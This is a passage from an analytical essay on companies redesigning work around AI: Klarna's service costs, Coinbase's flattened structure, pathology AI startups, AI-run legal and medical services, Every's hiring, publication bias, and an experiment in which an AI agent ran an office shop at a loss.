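| Service cost per user | 49 cents | 44 cents |

Total costs rose, but the cost per user fell by about a tenth. The chatbot was already running in both quarters, so the table doesn't show any initial savings from it. The table also doesn't separate customer service from other operations.

The latest accounts look less favourable. Klarna (2026) reports that these service costs reached $58 million in the second quarter of 2026, 14 percent more than a year earlier. Retail-News' *Payment* (2026) reports that revenue grew 12 percent in the third quarter. If service costs were still growing at 14 percent then, they were growing faster than revenue.

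Klarna also cites its smaller workforce, reporting in its results for late 2025 that headcount had fallen 49 percent since 2022 while revenue had grown 104 percent. The outsourced agents weren't part of that headcount, so replacing them can't explain the fall. Siemiatkowski has partly blamed his own overhiring for the losses that led Klarna to cut staff, according to Semafor's *CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski’s blunt truths about Klarna’s AI-first future*.

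Siemiatkowski expects the workforce to shrink from 3,000 to under 2,000 by 2030 without layoffs, because about 20 percent of employees leave each year (Fortune, 2026). At that rate, the workforce would fall to 1,920 after two years if the company hired nobody, so the target allows for a good deal of hiring.

Klarna is good evidence that an established company can move a lot of routine work to AI within months. But it started with outsourced work, which, like freelance work, is easier to hand over than an employee's job. According to CX Dive, Siemiatkowski later said the outside agents had moved to other clients of the companies that employed them, so "nobody lost their job". Nobody outside those companies has confirmed this.

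### Coinbase's flatter organisation

The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase changed its reporting lines as well as its tools. In May 2026 its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, announced it would cut 14 percent of its staff, just under 700 people. Fortune (2026) reports that Coinbase was getting rid of "pure managers" and having team leaders do the same kind of work as the people they supervised. It also planned small "AI-native pods", some with just one person directing AI agents that cover engineering, design and product management. Bitcoin Magazine (2026) adds that the company would have at most five layers below its top two executives, and that Armstrong wanted AI to write half of its code.

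These changes count as reorganisation, but the announcement describes a plan, not its results. Coinbase expected restructuring charges of $50 million to $60 million, according to Unchained's *Coinbase cuts 700 jobs and restructures around AI as crypto downturn deepens* (2026). That is roughly $70,000 to $90,000 per job cut, not counting the cost of any work the changes disrupted.

Coinbase also had an ordinary reason to cut jobs. In the fourth quarter of 2025, its revenue fell 21.6 percent and it lost $667 million. The price of Bitcoin was more than a third below its peak. Coinbase had already cut staff during market downturns in 2022 and 2023. The Block's *Coinbase cuts 14% of staff as it navigates downturn* (2026) reports that Armstrong gave both the market and AI as reasons, but investors would probably rather hear about a redesign than a slump.

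The next recovery in cryptocurrency trading will be a better test. If Coinbase handles its old volume of business with 14 percent fewer people, AI or the flatter structure probably helped. If it hires them back, the downturn was probably the main reason for the cuts.

### Accurate AI that hospitals didn't buy

Coinbase could order its engineers to use AI, but a company that sells AI tools has to persuade customers to change how they work. Companies that sold AI to pathologists found this very difficult. Pathologists diagnose cancer and other diseases by examining thin slices of tissue, usually on glass slides under a microscope. By 2017, AI could detect breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes about as accurately as pathologists.

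PathAI, founded in 2016, and Paige, founded in 2017, were two of the best-known pathology AI startups. By 2025, PathAI had lost 34 percent of its staff in two years and Paige had lost 44 percent, according to *What happened to pathology AI companies*, an Owl Posting essay by Abhishaike Mahajan. The essay relies partly on anecdotes from people in the industry.

The AI needed digital images, but most laboratories still used glass. A top-end scanner cost $150,000 to $250,000, and the hospital also had to pay for storage and software. If a laboratory examines 20,000 slides a year, a $200,000 scanner that lasts five years costs $2 per slide, before storage and software. If AI saves 30 seconds per slide and a pathologist costs $200 an hour, the saving is $1.67 per slide, so the laboratory loses money even if the AI is free. With 100,000 slides a year, the scanner costs only 40 cents per slide and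 the purchase may make sense. Steam engines suited large mills better than small ones for the same reason.

Many pathologists who had scanners still preferred the microscope. Moving a glass slide causes no delay, but the software lagged and needed several clicks for simple actions such as changing the magnification. AI also couldn't sign off a case under the current rules, so a hospital that bought it still had to pay a pathologist to make the diagnosis. Mahajan cites British studies that found little financial benefit.

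The AI also did only a small part of the job, marking suspicious areas on one slide. A pathologist with an ambiguous lung biopsy might look up the patient's earlier cancers, compare old slides, order another stain and read the scan report. One founder told Mahajan that pathologists work so fast that a tool would have to replace them to be worth buying. A tool can be accurate at one task and still save very little work, so hospitals may have turned the AI down for that reason rather than out of habit.

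Some hospitals have moved to digital slides anyway. In a comment on Owl Posting, a pathologist wrote that the Mayo Clinic in Rochester, Minnesota, had gone fully digital and that its pathologists wouldn't want to work elsewhere. The commenter said they could read cases from anywhere and easily compare old ones, and slides no longer went missing. Northwestern Medicine announced in 2025 that its 95 pathologists would use PathAI's system across 11 hospitals, according to CAP Today's *PathAI and Northwestern Medicine enter digital pathology collaborations* (2025).

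These are large, established organisations, and the benefits at Mayo came mostly from changes made alongside the scanners. A hospital that bought the same equipment but kept every pathologist next to the same microscope and archive of glass slides would miss most of those benefits. Mahajan observes that Proscia, which had recently raised $50 million, sells software for nearly all of a pathologist's workflow, with AI as one part of it.

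### Buying a firm in order to rebuild it

PathAI also bought an established pathology laboratory, Poplar Healthcare, in 2021 to avoid selling to reluctant laboratories. Hospitals could send their glass slides to PathAI, which would scan them itself. PathAI would also get Poplar's customers.

PathAI's laboratory had to compete with Labcorp and Quest, which together processed about 900,000 specimens a day and already had contracts with every major insurer. In 2024 PathAI sold its laboratory business to Quest. PathAI describes the sale as part of a partnership in which Quest also licensed PathAI's software, so an incumbent gained both the laboratory and access to the AI.

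Mahajan infers that AI didn't make the laboratory efficient enough to compete. One interviewee thought PathAI had bought the laboratory mainly for data to develop its products, in which case the sale might not have been a failure. Figures for labour per slide before and after the purchase would help decide between these explanations.

Larger companies then bought, or agreed to buy, the two startups. In August 2025 Tempus AI, a medical data company, acquired Paige for $81.25 million. Tempus wanted Paige partly for its data, which included nearly 7 million digitised slides, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Tempus claims AI pathology developer Paige in $81M deal*. Tempus paid less than 40 percent of what Paige had raised from investors (HMP Global Learning Network, 2025).

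PathAI did much better. In May 2026 the Swiss drug and diagnostics company Roche agreed to buy it for $750 million, plus up to $300 million if PathAI met certain targets. Roche (2026) expected the deal to close in the second half of the year, subject to regulators' approval. Roche already sold equipment and tests to laboratories around the world, and it evidently valued PathAI's technology highly.

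Investors are trying PathAI's approach to Poplar in other kinds of work. Thrive Holdings, set up by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital, buys accounting and IT services firms and introduces AI into them. OpenAI took a stake in Thrive Holdings in December 2025. Thrive Holdings and OpenAI both benefit if other owners and investors believe the method works, and private American companies generally don't have to publish audited accounts.

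Even audited profits wouldn't show how much AI had contributed. Suppose an investor buys ten accounting firms, each with $10 million in revenue and $1 million in profit. Merging their offices and payrolls saves each firm $300,000, and raising prices by 3 percent brings in another $300,000. Each firm's profit rises by 60 percent before anyone uses AI. A better measure would be the hours of work each tax return takes, compared with the hours at similar firms whose buyers merged them without redesigning the work.

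### New firms that sell the finished work

A new firm can also sell a finished service without buying an existing one. Artera analyses biopsies from men with prostate cancer and predicts whether a short course of hormone treatment would help them. Mahajan thinks a small AI laboratory has to offer a service like this, which human pathologists can't provide, because Labcorp and Quest would otherwise beat it on cost and logistics. If so, new firms in this industry are more likely to survive by adding a new service than by replacing existing workers.

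The English legal regulator authorised Garfield.Law in May 2025 as the first firm to provide legal services through AI. It helps small businesses recover unpaid debts, from the first letter to the small claims court. The client has to approve each step, the system doesn't suggest case law, and named solicitors remain responsible for the work. The authorisation removes one obstacle to such firms, but it doesn't show that Garfield recovers more money or uses less labour than an ordinary firm.

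Nolla Health, a new company in Utah's programme for testing AI in medicine, has gone further in removing the human check. Since October 2026 its AI has been able to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of skin treatments. Becker's Hospital Review reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. The redesigned claims office would similarly replace a signature on every file with an audit.

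These thresholds limit the risk but don't eliminate it. If the physician finds no serious mistakes in the first 100 cases, the true rate of such mistakes could still be as high as 3 percent, with 95 percent confidence. After 500 cases without one, that limit falls to 0.6 percent. Acne is a relatively safe place to start because mistakes with a cream are usually less harmful than mistakes with heart medicine. The pilot is too recent to show whether Nolla can treat patients more cheaply than an existing clinic, and existing clinics might be able to adopt the same design.

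The AI company Anthropic reports much deeper automation. According to Infobae's October 2026 account of its securities filing, Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September. Daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level, and engineers increasingly directed and reviewed the work instead of writing each line. Anthropic can face legal penalties for misleading investors, so the figures deserve more weight than an ordinary advertisement. But it had an incentive to present itself favorably because it was selling both its shares and Claude, and the amount of code doesn't show how much useful software the company produced.

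Anthropic is also an awkward example of a firm built around AI from its founding. When it started in 2021, its engineers had to write nearly all of their code themselves, and they moved to the new way of working later. Its case therefore shows that a young company can reorganise quickly, at least when it makes the technology and its employees are eager to use it.

### Every's growing staff

Every, a media and software company founded in 2020, automated much of its work and hired more people. It publishes a newsletter about AI and sells tools for writing, email and dictation. Its chief executive, Dan Shipper, says AI writes essentially all of its code, while people still write most of its essays.

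Every tripled its headcount, according to the title of an interview with Shipper, *Transcript*. In the interview, Shipper says that Every has grown from four people to around 30 since the days of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Platformer's *The website that created an AI clone of its editor in chief* reports that Every doubled from about 15 people to around 30 in a year. The figures probably differ because they start at different times. Every's spending on AI has also risen quickly, with one bill up 230 percent, according to its *Life After Automation*.

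Shipper thinks automation creates work for experts. AI lets people without training produce code and documents that are nearly right, and an expert then has to correct the work or build a system that catches the mistakes. At Every, for example, staff who aren't engineers propose changes to the software, and an engineer sometimes redoes them completely.

A simpler explanation is that Every was growing and could afford to hire. With only 12 to 15 people, it ran six software products and a daily newsletter, often with one engineer in charge of a whole product. If a company without AI would have needed 40 people for this, Every did without at least 25 jobs, but no count of layoffs would include them because nobody was laid off. Every hired more people when the products found customers, so total employment can rise even as each product takes less labour.

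Even a company that wants to automate a task may have to wait a long time. At Every, Shipper had been trying to automate the editor in chief's copy editing since GPT-3. This only recently started to work, after Every built an agent from 30,000 of the editor's past changes and the models got better at following instructions and using a web browser. The agent still makes mistakes, which the editor corrects. Every was small and its chief executive wanted to automate everything, so most of the delay came from the models rather than the organisation.

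Shipper has a commercial interest in this account because Every sells subscriptions to people who want to keep working with AI. He also suspects that companies in trouble lay people off and then blame AI. That fits Coinbase's situation, but it is hard to prove from outside.

### The cases nobody publishes

Cases like these can't show whether old or new firms succeed more often, because failures are much less likely than successes to become public. Suppose 100 old firms and 100 new ones try to redesign their work around AI, and 20 succeed in each group. Outsiders hear about 90 percent of the successes, half of the old firms' failures and 5 percent of the new firms' failures. Among the cases they hear about, 31 percent of the old firms and 82 percent of the new ones succeed, although the true rate is 20 percent for both.

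| | Successes published | Failures published | Apparent success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old firms | 18 | 40 | 31% |
| New firms | 18 | 4 | 82% |

The new firms appear far better, although both groups did equally well. This bias is plausible because journalists follow large companies and people can check their accounts. Klarna's rising service costs, for example, are public because it sells shares. A three-person insurer that fails because it trusted an AI agent too much may close its website without anyone reporting why.

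The bias can also run the other way, because an old company can quietly drop a failed pilot, while a startup that has raised a lot of money attracts attention when it fails. Paige's low price became known because the buyer disclosed it. Before anyone knows the outcome, researchers could list the firms that intend to redesign their work and follow all of them, which would avoid much of this problem.

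### Businesses run by AI agents

Anthropic published the failures in one of its experiments. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the products, set the prices and answered customers, while people at Andon Labs restocked the shelves.

The shop lost money. The model sold metal cubes for less than they cost, let customers talk it into discounts, and didn't pursue an offer of $100 for soft drinks that it could have bought for $15. The people working with the model had no old workflow to protect, and there were no departments to object, so the main problem was the model's judgment.

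Later that year Anthropic repeated the experiment with newer models and better tools, and the shop mostly stopped selling at a loss. Requiring the agent to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price helped considerably, while adding a second AI agent as its manager helped much less. The shop had almost no human staff but still needed some of the rules that make older companies slow, although an agent can follow a new rule as soon as someone writes it down.

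The experiment was small, and many of the customers were Anthropic employees who enjoyed trying to trick the model. A shop open to the public is a harder test. The *'tech economics' directory* on Branwen's website lists one in San Francisco called Andon Market, which sells books, games, candles and ceramics and describes itself as the city's first "AI-owned" boutique. To show that such a business can compete, the shop would have to cover rent, stock, the wages of anyone who does the physical work, and the cost of the AI and of the people who step in when the AI makes a mistake.
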